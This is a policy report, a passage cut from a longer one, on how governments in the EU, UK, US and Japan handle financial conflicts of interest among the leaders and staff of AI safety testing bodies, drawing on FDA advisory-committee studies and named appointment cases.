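The European Union is stricter with its own AI experts. Article 68 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act created a scientific panel to help enforce the law, and requires its members to show they are independent of any provider of AI systems. The European Commission appointed the panel's experts, who can number up to 60, on 1 June 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act). They advise on how to evaluate and classify models, and can formally alert the EU's AI Office to a systemic risk.

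The European Commission's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025) bars experts on the panel from working for an AI provider during their term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interest that might compromise their independence. Under this rule, Matt Clifford, who chaired the British research agency ARIA when he accepted a job at Anthropic, could not have held that job while sitting on the panel.

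The rule is narrower than the word "independent" suggests. It bans jobs and contracts during the term, so a researcher who left a laboratory the month before the term began could apparently comply. The clause does not mention shares, which would have to be disclosed in the declaration.

The Commission's success in finding 60 experts weakens the claim that nobody outside the companies understands AI. But panel members give advice, and with up to 60 of them the Commission can do without any one. AISI needs a full-time director, and far fewer people are able and willing to do that job and have no ties to the companies. Britain could still adopt the European minimum, since the leader of a testing body doesn't need to work for an AI company at the same time.

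### Do financial ties change people's judgement?

No one has measured how private interests affect the leaders of AI safety bodies, who are too few to study statistically. The best comparison is with the FDA's advisory committees, panels of outside experts who review evidence on a drug and often vote on questions such as whether the FDA should approve it. The agency makes the final decision. Members declare their financial ties before each meeting and their votes are public, so researchers can compare the ties with the votes. In these studies, the sponsor is the company whose drug is under review.

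*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but committees rarely excluded anyone. The voting analysis used one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about specific drugs. The person entering the votes could not see who had a conflict.

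Members with any conflict were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues without one (relative risk 1.10, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). Removing their votes would have made the result less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have reversed the majority at any of them.

Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to support the drug, while ties to the sponsor showed no clear effect. Lurie and colleagues suggest that members with any industry tie may be friendlier to industry in general. They warn that the 11 meetings they could use to study sponsor ties were too few to detect much.

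In 2005, an FDA committee considered the risks of three painkillers. Members who had taken consulting fees from the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for the other members. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor, the company whose product was under review, were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49). If half of the members without ties voted yes, this would mean about 60% of those with ties only to the sponsor did. The effect was largest among members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone (odds ratio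 4.97), which in the same example would mean about 83% voting yes. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no significant bias.

These studies do not rule out the possibility that companies hire experts who already like their products, in which case the fee did not cause the vote. Kanter, as she now signs her work, has since addressed this by using 21 years of data to compare how the same people voted with and without a tie. The timing of drug reviews, which was outside their control, made this comparison possible. Her results appear in the programme of the American Economic Association's conference session *Expertise, Regulatory Incentives, and Oversight in Health Care* (2026). A tie to the sponsor made a member 15 percentage points more likely to vote in its favour, while a tie to a competitor made no difference. Committees were also more likely to support the sponsor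 when more of their members had ties to it.

The bias appeared mostly in questions other than approval, such as the safety of drugs already on sale. This matters for AI because much of AISI's work is judging how dangerous a product is, without deciding whether to license it.

Other economists are less worried. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. They also found that after a law in practice kept conflicted experts off the committees, the average member's expertise fell sharply and votes for approval went up, possibly because the best experts had been the hardest to satisfy.

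The economists Kyle and Camara reached a similar view in *Experts and Financial Ties*, using a different method. Members with industry ties published more and won more public research grants. Kyle and Camara used a statistical model to separate each member's skill from the bias associated with financial ties. Members with ties tended to be more skilled and to vote for the drug more often, but removing the ties would have changed the votes only slightly.

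Kanter's comparison seems the most convincing on whether ties cause bias, because a person's expertise does not change much from one meeting to the next. Cooper and Golec are more useful on what happens when a government excludes everyone with a tie. The two findings are compatible, since a financial tie to the company under review can bias an expert and a ban on all industry ties can still make a committee worse. Kanter recommends fewer members with ties to the sponsor but would still allow members with ties to competitors.

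### How far the evidence applies to AI

Departments should ask which companies a candidate has ties to and how close those ties are. A stake in a company whose models the institute tests is far more worrying than a past investment in an area such as medical software. The advisory board result also suggests that a continuing role at a company deserves particular suspicion.

The drug studies probably understate the danger from large shareholdings. When Lurie and colleagues wrote, the FDA automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in a company that the meeting could affect, so the votes show how people behave with fairly small interests. An early investor in an AI laboratory might have millions of pounds at stake.

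A committee also has protections that a single leader lacks. The typical meeting in the 2006 study had nine members and four consultants, who heard one another's arguments before voting. *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, a working paper on the FDA, found that this discussion made decisions significantly more accurate. An AISI director has colleagues to argue with, but also helps decide which questions they work on. Most of those choices never come to a recorded vote, so researchers could not study them in the same way.

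The FDA can replace a member for one meeting if that member has a conflict of interest, but an AISI director with ties to a leading laboratory would have such a conflict several times a year.

There is least evidence about loyalty to a former employer, which is a common tie among AI researchers. *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research on medical recommendations and found that financial conflicts were associated with more favourable ones, though other differences between the experts might explain part of this. It was unclear whether non-financial conflicts had any effect. A department that worries about a candidate's old friendships is therefore acting out of caution, with little evidence either way.

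On balance, the evidence supports keeping people out of decisions about companies they have a financial stake in, but it does not support a ban on appointing anyone who has worked in AI.

### Testing a candidate against the post's decisions

A department can turn this into a test of whether a particular person suits a particular post, and should write it down before it has a favourite candidate. The FDA used to publish a ten-step method for weighing a member's conflict against the need for that member's expertise. It withdrew the method in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026. GAO concluded that the public could not tell whether the agency was making these decisions consistently.

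A workable version has five steps:

1. List the decisions that the post-holder will make in the first year. A good job advert contains most of them.
2. Mark the central decisions, meaning those that are the main reason for having the post.
3. Compare the list with the candidate's shares, jobs, recent employers and close family's interests, and note every decision that they touch.
4. Remove a mark only if the candidate has agreed to a measure that ends the conflict, such as selling the shares.
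5. If central decisions are still marked, refuse the candidate or redesign the post. After a redesign, go through the list again.

Officials who urgently need to fill the post will be tempted to mark too little, so someone not responsible for the recruitment should do the third and fourth steps.

In this hypothetical example, Ruth Calder applies to be director of a body like AISI, which tests models from five laboratories. She left one of them, Laboratory X, eight months ago and still owns £3 million of its shares. She also sits on the advisory board of a start-up that sells software for testing AI. The decisions in the table are based mainly on the duties in AISI's 2026 advert.

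| Decision in the first year | Central? | Interests that touch it | After she sells the shares and leaves the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise ministers on what new models can do | Yes | Shares, former job | Marked for advice about X |
| Negotiate access with the five laboratories | Yes | Shares, former job | Marked for talks with X |
| Help choose which models to test first | Yes | Shares, former job | Marked |
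| Brief the security services on dangerous findings | Yes | Shares, former job | Marked for findings about X |
| Set aims for international cooperation | Yes | Shares | Clear |
| Organise and recruit staff | Yes | None | Clear |
| Buy testing software | No | Advisory board seat | Clear |

As things stand, Calder has an interest in five of the six central decisions, so the department should refuse her. If she sells the shares and leaves the board, most of the remaining conflicts will concern only Laboratory X. The exception is the choice of which models to test first. Because that choice compares X with its rivals, she cannot recuse herself from only the part about X.

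The department could redesign the post by giving that choice, and all other decisions about X, to the chief research officer. Calder would still negotiate with four laboratories, advise ministers on their models and run the organisation. Those duties make up a substantial job, and she could reasonably hold it provided that the chief research officer has no ties to X.

Either of two changes in the facts would reverse this decision. If Laboratory X did not allow her to sell her shares, she would keep a financial interest in the company, and the department should choose someone else. It should also choose someone else if X's models were so far ahead that most of the important warnings to ministers would be about them, because she would have to leave the most important part of the job to a colleague.

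## Choosing the form of appointment

If the department decides to appoint Ruth Calder to the redesigned post, it still has to choose what kind of official she will be. A minister could appoint her directly, or she could join the civil service. In the United States she might also work as a contractor or on loan from a university. The form of appointment determines which conflict rules apply and who can act if she breaks them. Moncef Slaoui, for example, avoided the usual disclosure rules at Operation Warp Speed because he was a contractor.

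### Three routes into a British post

The quickest route is a direct ministerial appointment, in which a minister fills a post without the regulated public appointments process. The permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, agrees with the appointee on any steps to mitigate conflicts of interest. This route suits an investor who wants to keep their firm, but managing the conflicts depends almost entirely on the terms the department writes for that person, as it did with Ian Hogarth at AISI.

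Standing rules require civil servants to get their department's permission for outside work that might conflict with the job, and allow the department to discipline or dismiss them. The department must normally recruit them on merit through fair and open competition, which takes time but lets other candidates apply.

The third route is to hire a civil servant under an exception to open competition. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* explains that the Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, can allow this if the needs of the service justify it or if the hiring supports a government employment scheme. The ten categories of exception include temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. Departments can usually make temporary appointments themselves, subject to later audit, but they need the Commission's approval in advance for anyone at or above Pay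 Band 2, the second tier of the senior civil service, or on equivalent pay.

After public interest in several appointments, the Commission reviewed the exceptions that departments had made on their own authority in July and August 2024. It was "largely satisfied", but recommended clearer justifications and more than one stage of approval. When it checked again in December 2025, only about half the organisations had fully carried out its recommendations.

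An exception to open competition changes how someone gets a civil service job and often how long they stay, but the ordinary conduct rules for civil servants still apply. An insider hired this way is therefore under firmer standing rules than one whom a minister appoints directly, also without a competition.

### AISI's class approvals

AISI has used exceptions to open competition for more than a single specialist hire. In 2024 it told the Civil Service Commission that it was trying to recruit people who expected to go from application to starting work in about a week. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the department said it avoided open competition because the team had to be running quickly and needed technical skills that the rest of government did not have.

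The Commission responded with a pilot of "class approvals". A department normally asks the Commission to approve a named person for a senior post. Under a class approval, the Commission approves a type of appointment in advance, and the department can then hire several people without returning each time. AISI had to keep to agreed kinds of role, put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews, and report its appointments so that the Commission could check that it was meeting the conditions. The first approvals covered a small number of people. The Commission raised the limit as AISI's reporting improved, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

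The Civil Service Commission publishes the names of senior appointees every six months. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, which covers April to September 2025, lists 15 people at AISI. They include Vicky Langstone as head of testing, Benjamin Hilton as head of alignment and Ben Dewar-Powell as chief information security officer. Several others are engineers, who can appear on the list because of their pay even if they manage nobody. All 15 had temporary appointments of 24 months, while everyone listed for other programmes was on secondment.

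This is more than many employers disclose, but it covers only recruitment. The list gives each person's job title and length of appointment, but not their previous employer or shareholdings. It omits anyone below the pay threshold and people whose names the Commission has withheld for confidentiality. The Commission's account of the conditions describes interviews and types of role but does not mention financial interests. AISI may check those separately, and it should, because a week would be very little time to examine a researcher's shares in a private company.

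The two-year term also means that staff on a testing team have to think about their next job almost from the start, and their most likely employers are the companies whose models they test. AISI could reduce this pressure by offering good staff an extension well before their terms end.

### What section 208 forbids

American law starts from a criminal prohibition, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). Federal officials must not work on a government matter if they know that they, or certain people and organisations close to them, stand to gain or lose money from it. The prohibition covers advice and recommendations as well as decisions.

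The US federal conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, treats the financial interests of an official's spouse, minor children and business partners as the official's own. The same applies to any organisation where the official is an employee, director, trustee or partner, or with which they are negotiating a future job. If Hogarth had held an equivalent post as an American official, the financial interests of his venture fund, Plural, would have counted as his. The law does not cover an official who only hopes that a laboratory will hire them one day.

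The prohibition applies only to a "particular matter", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) defines as one focused on the interests of specific people or of "a discrete and identifiable class of persons". This includes a rule that applies only to meat-packing companies, but not a health and safety rule for every employer in the country. The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest, although the sum can be small. The official's part in it must be substantial, so a personnel specialist who owns shares in a company under investigation may still tell the investigators how many staff they can hire.

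Under this test, a contract with one AI laboratory is clearly a particular matter, and an evaluation of its newest model almost certainly is too. A standard aimed at the few companies that build frontier models closely resembles the meat-packing rule. A national AI strategy that affects most of the economy probably falls outside the definition. An official who owns a large stake in an AI company could therefore help write the strategy without breaking section 208, but could not help test the company's model.

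Section 208 also does not cover loyalty to a former employer. In an example from the regulations, an environmental engineer inspects a waste company where he used to work. He has a fixed pension from the company, but section 208 does not bar him from the inspection because it will not affect the company's ability to pay him. A separate, non-criminal rule still requires him to consider whether a reasonable person would question his impartiality. If Calder were subject to the American rules and had sold her shares in Laboratory X, she would be in much the same position.

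### Five forms of American appointment

A regular employee is subject to the full set of rules. Open Casebook's *Regulatory Design* lists a prohibition on conflicts of interest and limits on outside income, gifts and the use of non-public information. Senior employees must file public financial disclosures, while those in more junior but sensitive jobs file confidential ones.

Section 208 also applies to special government employees (SGEs), but they can keep an outside job, and that employer may pay them for the time they spend on government work. An SGE's disclosure is public only if the person ranks above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale, and serves for more than 60 days. In *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025*, a summary of their bill to tighten these rules, Senator Warren and Representative Stansbury (2025), both Democrats, put the number of SGEs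 at roughly 40,000 and complain that in practice SGEs rarely have to recuse themselves or sell holdings. One of their examples is Eric Schmidt, who sat on a Defense Department technology advisory board while chairing Alphabet, Google's parent company. They worry most about SGEs who give high-level policy advice, such as David Sacks, the investor whom President Trump chose to help guide his AI policy.

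Special government employee (SGE) status is a poor fit for the director of a testing body. The limit is 130 days in a year, which a person working five days a week would reach in six months. Keeping an outside job could be a larger obstacle. GAO's *DOGE* (2026), an audit of staff at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), gives the example of an SGE whose company competes for transport contracts. If a new assignment involved sensitive data about the company's competitors, the agency could require the SGE to leave the company first, unless an exemption or waiver applied. The same problem would arise if an AI laboratory's employee had access to a rival's unreleased model while serving as an SGE.

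Warren and Stansbury say that about 97% of SGEs sit on advisory committees. The law requires more openness about how these committees work, but makes it easier for members to get permission to take part despite a conflict. This easier permission is reasonable for one of a dozen members but harder to defend for the chair. The bill would hold chairs to the stricter test that applies to other officials.

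Section 208 does not apply to contractors because they are not government employees. ACUS, the federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, describes a "substantial disparity" between the rules for government employees and the rules for contractors' staff, which vary by agency. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (*Scope of subpart*) sets conflict rules for contractors' employees, but only those who help the government with purchasing. An agency that hired a contractor to evaluate AI models would have to write most of the protections against conflicts of interest into the contract.

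The last form is a loan. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, an agency can borrow someone from a university or nonprofit, which often keeps paying their salary. The Act treats borrowed staff as federal employees for purposes of section 208, so they must stay out of matters that affect their home institution's finances.

### Who can act on a breach

The table compares the forms. The two British civil service routes share a row because the same conduct rules apply to both.

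| Form | May the outside job continue? | Is disclosure public? | Is sale of shares required? | Who grants exceptions? | Who can punish a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK direct ministerial appointment | Yes, if the department agrees | It varies; Hogarth's was | Only if the agreed terms require it | The department | The minister, by ending the appointment |
| UK civil servant, by competition or exception | Only with permission | Mostly not; some senior staff's outside work | Only if the department requires it | The department | The department, by discipline or dismissal |
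| US regular employee | Sometimes, within limits | Yes for senior staff | Not usually; recusal may be enough | The official responsible for the appointment | The Justice Department; the agency |
| US SGE | Yes | Only if senior and serving over 60 days | Not usually; recusal may be enough | The official responsible for the appointment | The Justice Department; the agency |
| US advisory committee member serving as an SGE | Yes | Usually not | Not usually | The official responsible for the appointment, on an easier test | The Justice Department; the agency |
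| US contractor | Yes, unless the contract forbids it | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | The agency | The agency, through the contract |
| US staff on loan | Yes, at the home institution | Depends on the post | Not usually; recusal may be enough | The official responsible for the appointment | The Justice Department; the agency, which can also end the loan |

American law sets much harsher penalties than British law. A breach of section 208 can bring up to a year in prison, or five if it was wilful. Britain punishes bribery and serious abuse of office but has no direct counterpart to section 208, and the more likely risk for an official with an ordinary conflict is losing the post.

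Prosecutors can only act on breaches that someone has noticed, though, and agencies are mostly left to detect these themselves. Each agency has its own ethics officer, who reviews disclosures and advises staff. The Office of Government Ethics writes the rules and inspects agencies' ethics programmes, but told GAO that it does not oversee individual employees. Public Citizen's *Ethics Rules that Apply to SGEs and Elon Musk* called the lack of guidance and enforcement the greatest obstacle to applying the rules to Musk, an SGE at the White House and the best-known leader of DOGE.

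GAO's audit shows how little an outsider can establish when agencies do not cooperate. GAO identified 206 DOGE staff in the Executive Office of the President, at least 27 of whom were SGEs. For more than 150 others, it could not determine whether they were SGEs. Nine agencies supplied information on 64 people and reported that 38 had filed financial disclosures with them. Some of the rest may have filed elsewhere, but ten agencies and the Executive Office did not provide their records. The Office of Government Ethics had not reviewed the Executive Office's ethics programme since 2023.

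Someone who will run tests or negotiate with laboratories is best appointed as a regular employee in the United States or a civil servant in Britain. A direct ministerial appointment can work for a part-time chair if the department publishes the terms, as it did with Hogarth. There seems to be no good reason to have a contractor lead such a body. If a candidate refuses to accept an employee's obligations, that is a reason to look for someone else.

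### The dispute over Biden's AI staff

Loaned staff became controversial because of who funded the institutions that lent them. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) examined the case of Benjamin Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House on loan from Georgetown University, where he worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had moved to the White House in 2021 and hired him.

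Critics object to the funding links between CSET, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that supplied almost all of CSET's money, gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, about when Matheny and Buchanan entered government. Buchanan then helped design restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

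Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had made a broader version of this charge in 2024. Axios reported that he wrote to several agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Transportation Department, to ask about AI staff on loan. He argued that large AI companies were using such staff to influence policy "from the inside", and he named Moskovitz. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* presented the issue as technology companies paying officials' wages.

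That description does not fit Buchanan well. Georgetown paid his salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. The description fits better when a nonprofit pays the salary itself, as the law allows. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* described such an arrangement at the Horizon Institute, which places technology fellows in government. Horizon replied that its fellowship does not pursue particular policies or screen candidates for their views.

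Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had answered only to the President and senior White House staff. He said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, and that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

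Buchanan's defence and his critics' concern can both be right. Section 208 would have kept him out of matters affecting Georgetown's finances, because the university still employed him. It does not cover a donor to his employer, or a company in which that donor has invested. He could therefore have complied fully with the law while a reasonable outsider still doubted his impartiality towards Anthropic.

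The published account contains no evidence that Moskovitz or Anthropic told him what to do. Anthropic's support for chip controls shows that it agreed with him, but many people with no stake in the company also wanted to restrict China's access to chips. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This ended his personal interest in the shares, but a charity that holds them has its own reason to want Anthropic to do well.

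Such indirect funding would matter more at a testing body than in work on export controls, which affect a whole industry. A researcher on loan to CAISI might evaluate an Anthropic model while a foundation with Anthropic shares paid for that researcher's permanent job. The agency should ask the lending institution to list its largest funders and their main investments in AI companies. It could then keep the researcher away from those companies' models, even though section 208 does not require it.

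The Trump administration's Tech Force programme brings technology workers into government temporarily. In its complaint *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest*, the watchdog group CREW said it was unclear what safeguards would apply when these workers returned to the private sector.

### Japan's director and her company job

Japan has gone further than Britain or the United States in letting the operational head of its institute keep a job in business. Akiko Murakami became director of the Japan AI Safety Institute in April 2024, the same month she became chief data officer of Sompo Japan, an insurer where she was already an executive. A year later its parent company, Sompo Holdings, made her chief data officer for the whole group, according to her career summary in Murakami (2025), *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて*. She still listed both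 the institute and group posts in May 2026, and was still the institute's director that July.

Her public role carries influence. The director chairs the steering committee that assesses the institute's projects, while a council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). The institute also publishes guides to evaluating AI and testing its safeguards. In *JAI-Trust*, a presentation on a project to build safety benchmarks for generative AI in Japan, Murakami (2026) described the institute as a neutral public third party.

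Murakami's conflict is milder than it would be if she worked for an AI laboratory, because an insurer mostly uses AI and does not build frontier models. But Sompo could gain or lose from the institute's work. A demanding safety standard might raise the cost of the AI systems it buys, and an insurer might want to insure against AI failures that the institute helps to define. Under the American rule, Sompo's financial interests would count as hers, and she would have to stay out of any particular matter that affected them.

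The terms on which she holds both posts do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how she divides her time, which employer pays for it, or whether she recuses herself when a project affects insurers. Sompo may well have agreed sensible limits with the government. Japan could easily publish them, and doing so would support the institute's claim to be neutral.

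## Declaring and publishing interests

A department can manage only the conflicts it knows about, so most appointments in Britain and the United States begin with the appointee declaring his or her private interests. The department may then publish some of these in a register of interests. In several British cases, officials knew about an interest long before the public did.

### What an appointee has to declare

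Direct ministerial appointees in Britain must follow the Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019*, which requires them to declare any private interest, their own or a close relative's, that conflicts with their public duties or might seem to. They should generally declare all financial interests, and should declare any other interest that a reasonable member of the public would think might influence them.

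The code does not list the kinds of financial interest, so each department has to decide what to ask. A form that asked only about shares could miss other interests. Ruth Calder, the hypothetical candidate from Laboratory X, would declare her £3 million of shares. She might also have options, which are rights to buy more shares later at a fixed price and can become very valuable if the company grows. If she had invested in a venture capital fund, the fund might own part of a rival laboratory without her having chosen that investment. A partner in such a fund usually also gets a share of its profits.

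Appointees also declare directorships and other outside roles, including unpaid ones, because these can create loyalties. Departments' policies differ on which relatives they cover. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's policy extends to cousins and in-laws, while the Cabinet Office's does not specify who counts as family.

Appointees must refuse any gift or hospitality that might appear to compromise their judgement. They tell the body's chief executive about every offer, and anything they accept goes in a public register.

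The British rules are weakest on future jobs. The code requires appointees to inform the chair or the department before they take another post during their term, but it does not mention early talks about one. An appointee could therefore discuss a job with a laboratory for months before having to tell anyone. American officials who file public disclosures must notify their ethics office within three working days of starting to negotiate for a job outside government.

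### Who reads the declaration

The UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026) sets a stricter procedure for higher-risk appointments, such as those in a high-profile policy area or close to ministers' decisions. The head of an AI safety body would almost certainly be one. The department searches public sources for problems, and the candidate completes a formal declaration. A senior civil servant then interviews the candidate about conflicts and records the outcome. The permanent secretary summarises the risks and proposed mitigations for the secretary of state, and the appointing minister decides. The interview is optional for lower-risk appointments.

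Civil servants usually declare their interests to a line manager. Under the UK government's *Declaration and management of outside interests* (2024), they do this before joining and when they change roles, and senior civil servants also do so every year. In the United States, the agency's ethics officer reads the declaration. A line manager may know little about conflicts of interest, and an ethics officer may know little about the official's work, so for a technical post at a testing body it would make sense for both to read the declaration.

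Ministers and their political advisers must declare all their interests on a standard form, "even where they do not believe they pose a potential conflict", according to the National Audit Office's *Managing conflicts of interest good practice guide* (2024). Other officials have more discretion over what they declare. The rule for ministers seems better for the leader of an AI safety body too, because people are badly placed to judge whether their own interests matter.

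### British registers and American forms

Senior American officials file a public disclosure, OGE Form 278e, within 30 days of starting and then every year. They list investments worth more than $1,000 and give a value range for each. They also list outside positions and any agreement about a future job, and they report most share trades within 45 days. Anyone can ask for a copy. The confidential disclosure for more junior staff, OGE Form 450, covers similar interests but leaves out their value, and their agency does not release it.

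| | UK board members and direct ministerial appointees | UK senior civil servants | US public form | US confidential form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares to declare | In general, all | Those whose value the official's work could raise | Above $1,000, in value bands | Above $1,000, without values |
| Other people covered | Close family | Partner, close family and close friends | Spouse and dependent children | Spouse and dependent children |
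| Main reader | The department or public body | Line manager | Ethics officer | Ethics officer |
| What the public can see | Relevant interests | Relevant interests of board-level officials; only outside jobs of the rest | The whole form, on request | Nothing |
| Regular update | Register refreshed twice a year | Yearly | Yearly, plus most share trades | Yearly |

British officials declare the interests of more people, but the American public form is much more useful to an outsider because it gives the value of holdings. A British register can make a £500 holding look the same as one worth £5 million. In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent department, refused to release the value of Matt Clifford's shareholdings because it considered this personal data. Publishing values in bands would protect some of his privacy and still show readers which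 holdings were large.

The British rules may also leave the public knowing less about the investments of AISI's full-time director than about those of its part-time chair. The chair, Ian Hogarth, had a public register of interests. The director, Henry de Zoete, is a start-up investor. If he is a senior civil servant below the level of the department's board, as the head of an institute within a department normally would be, the department has to publish only his outside employment.

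It is also unclear whether direct appointees have to declare their interests publicly. The Cabinet Office's code says they do. Cabinet Office minister Thomas-Symonds repeated this in February in a written answer to Parliament, *Ministers* (2026), and said that public bodies should update their registers twice a year. But four months later, the UK government issued a model appointment letter under which appointees declare their interests to the department, and "The Department will determine whether any interests should be published". This wording is closer to current practice. When an MP asked for a promise that all direct appointees' declarations would appear on the government's website, Thomas-Symonds replied in *Public Appointments* (2025) that publishing details of appointments was up to individual departments.

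### Late and incomplete registers

Hogarth became chair in June 2023, but *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* first appeared on 18 October 2024, sixteen months later. The public could not consult a register of his interests for more than half of his published term.

A freedom of information request seems to have prompted the change. On 12 September 2024 someone asked DSIT for the declarations of Clifford and another investor, Saul Klein. According to DSIT's *Response* (2024), the department published Clifford's register on the day it replied, 10 October, in recognition of "the wider public interest". It opened a collection of registers on its website on 14 October and added Hogarth's on 18 October (DSIT, 2024). Clifford had been advising on AI safety since August 2023, and his work as lead reviewer of the government's AI action plan had formally ended in early September 2024. The requester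 also asked how many potential conflicts officials had identified in that work, and the department replied that it did not hold a total.

The two registers differ in how much detail they give. DSIT's register, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, names about 40 companies in which he invested directly, and six private funds. Hogarth's register names the investments that officials thought conflicted with AISI's work, but not the others he had declared, which they judged to be outside its scope. Readers cannot check that judgment, though it may well have been right.

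Read together, the registers also show financial ties between Hogarth and Clifford that are not identified in either one. Hogarth chaired Phasecraft, a quantum software company in which Clifford owned shares. Clifford was also an investor in Plural Platform, which appears to belong to Hogarth's venture capital firm. Clifford was AISI's vice-chair, so these ties connected its two most senior outside figures. There is no sign that the ties affected a decision, but they would have made either man a poor choice to oversee the other's conflicts.

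The research agency ARIA, which Clifford also chaired, publishes less than DSIT. ARIA says in its *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* that it collects personal shareholdings and the interests of "connected individuals" but does not publish them. Clifford's shares could therefore be found on DSIT's website but not on ARIA's. ARIA promises to update the register every quarter, but the version of 9 January 2026 still listed Clifford as the Prime Minister's adviser, a post he had reportedly left in July 2025.

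Quarterly updates can be too slow even when they are published on time. According to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026), officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford planned to join Anthropic, but the public did not find out until 2 September.

Other registers leave out financial interests on principle. The Cabinet Office (2025) publishes its board members' interests only if it judges them relevant to their roles. In a 2026 register, the UK government states that one appointee, a manager at the defence AI company Helsing, has "declared and managed" all financial interests, without naming any. The public therefore learns that a process took place but cannot judge the result.

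The interests of advisers to AISI's programmes may be even harder to check. The institute's Alignment Project funds research on keeping AI systems under control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on its advisory board and also leads a project it funds at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. Kahl's (2026) blog post *One Expert, Many Seats* describes a question in the House of Lords about what interests the board's members had declared and when they had to recuse themselves. The government replied that LawZero would receive up to £697,756 and that the board had no role in choosing grants. Keeping the board out of grant decisions is an important safeguard, but the government's answer did not address the declarations.

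### Clifford's role at Hakluyt Capital

Clifford's place on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital is the clearest case of a department not publishing an interest it knew about. Hakluyt Capital is a £40 million fund that invests in AI and grew out of the corporate advisory firm Hakluyt. Varun Chandra, who created the fund, had become Keir Starmer's business adviser and reportedly kept an interest in it. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* reported the omission in January 2025.

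Matt Clifford joined the advisory board of the fund Hakluyt Capital in June 2024, and the government asked him to lead its AI action plan the following month. In January 2025 Keir Starmer accepted all 50 of his recommendations and made him AI opportunities adviser. Clifford's register of interests did not list Hakluyt Capital. When the newsletter Democracy for Sale asked why, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied that he had left the board, although the fund's website still listed him. The fund then said he had stepped down the previous week, when the newsletter had started asking questions.

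Clifford said that the role was unpaid and that he had not attended any board meetings or advised on any AI company. DSIT said he had "declared all relevant outside interests with the department in full" and had agreed mitigations with the permanent secretary. Democracy for Sale understood that he had told officials about Hakluyt. If so, he met his duty to inform the department, which chose not to tell the public.

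Clifford's departure in January cannot explain the omission, because the register had been public since October and he was on the advisory board throughout that time. Officials may have thought that an unpaid and inactive role was not "relevant", the word DSIT used. That would be hard to defend, because the fund invested in AI companies while Clifford was helping to write the government's AI policy, and a reasonable outsider would want to know about that connection. Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, called the decision not to publish all of Clifford's interests a "failure of government".

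DSIT updated the register in February 2025 but still left out Hakluyt. The entry for previous outside roles was "None declared".

A second omission involved a stake of about 12 per cent in the health software firm Accurx. Entrepreneur First, the investment company that Clifford co-founded, held the stake on behalf of him and other investors. The February register lists Clifford as an unpaid director of Accurx but does not mention the stake. Accurx had earned at least £27 million from the NHS in four years. The department reportedly kept Entrepreneur First's investments out of the register because they were commercially sensitive. Clifford said he had never worked on any health policy that affected Accurx.

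A similar case emerged in December 2026 at Sovereign AI, a government fund that backs British AI companies and has no role in safety testing. Williamson (2026) reported in *Revealed*, based on leaked conflict-of-interest disclosures, that the fund's head, the former venture capitalist Suzanne Ashman, still had an interest in three start-ups it supports. The disclosures suggest that she had told officials about her interests, but the public learned of them through the leak.

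### Conflict management across government

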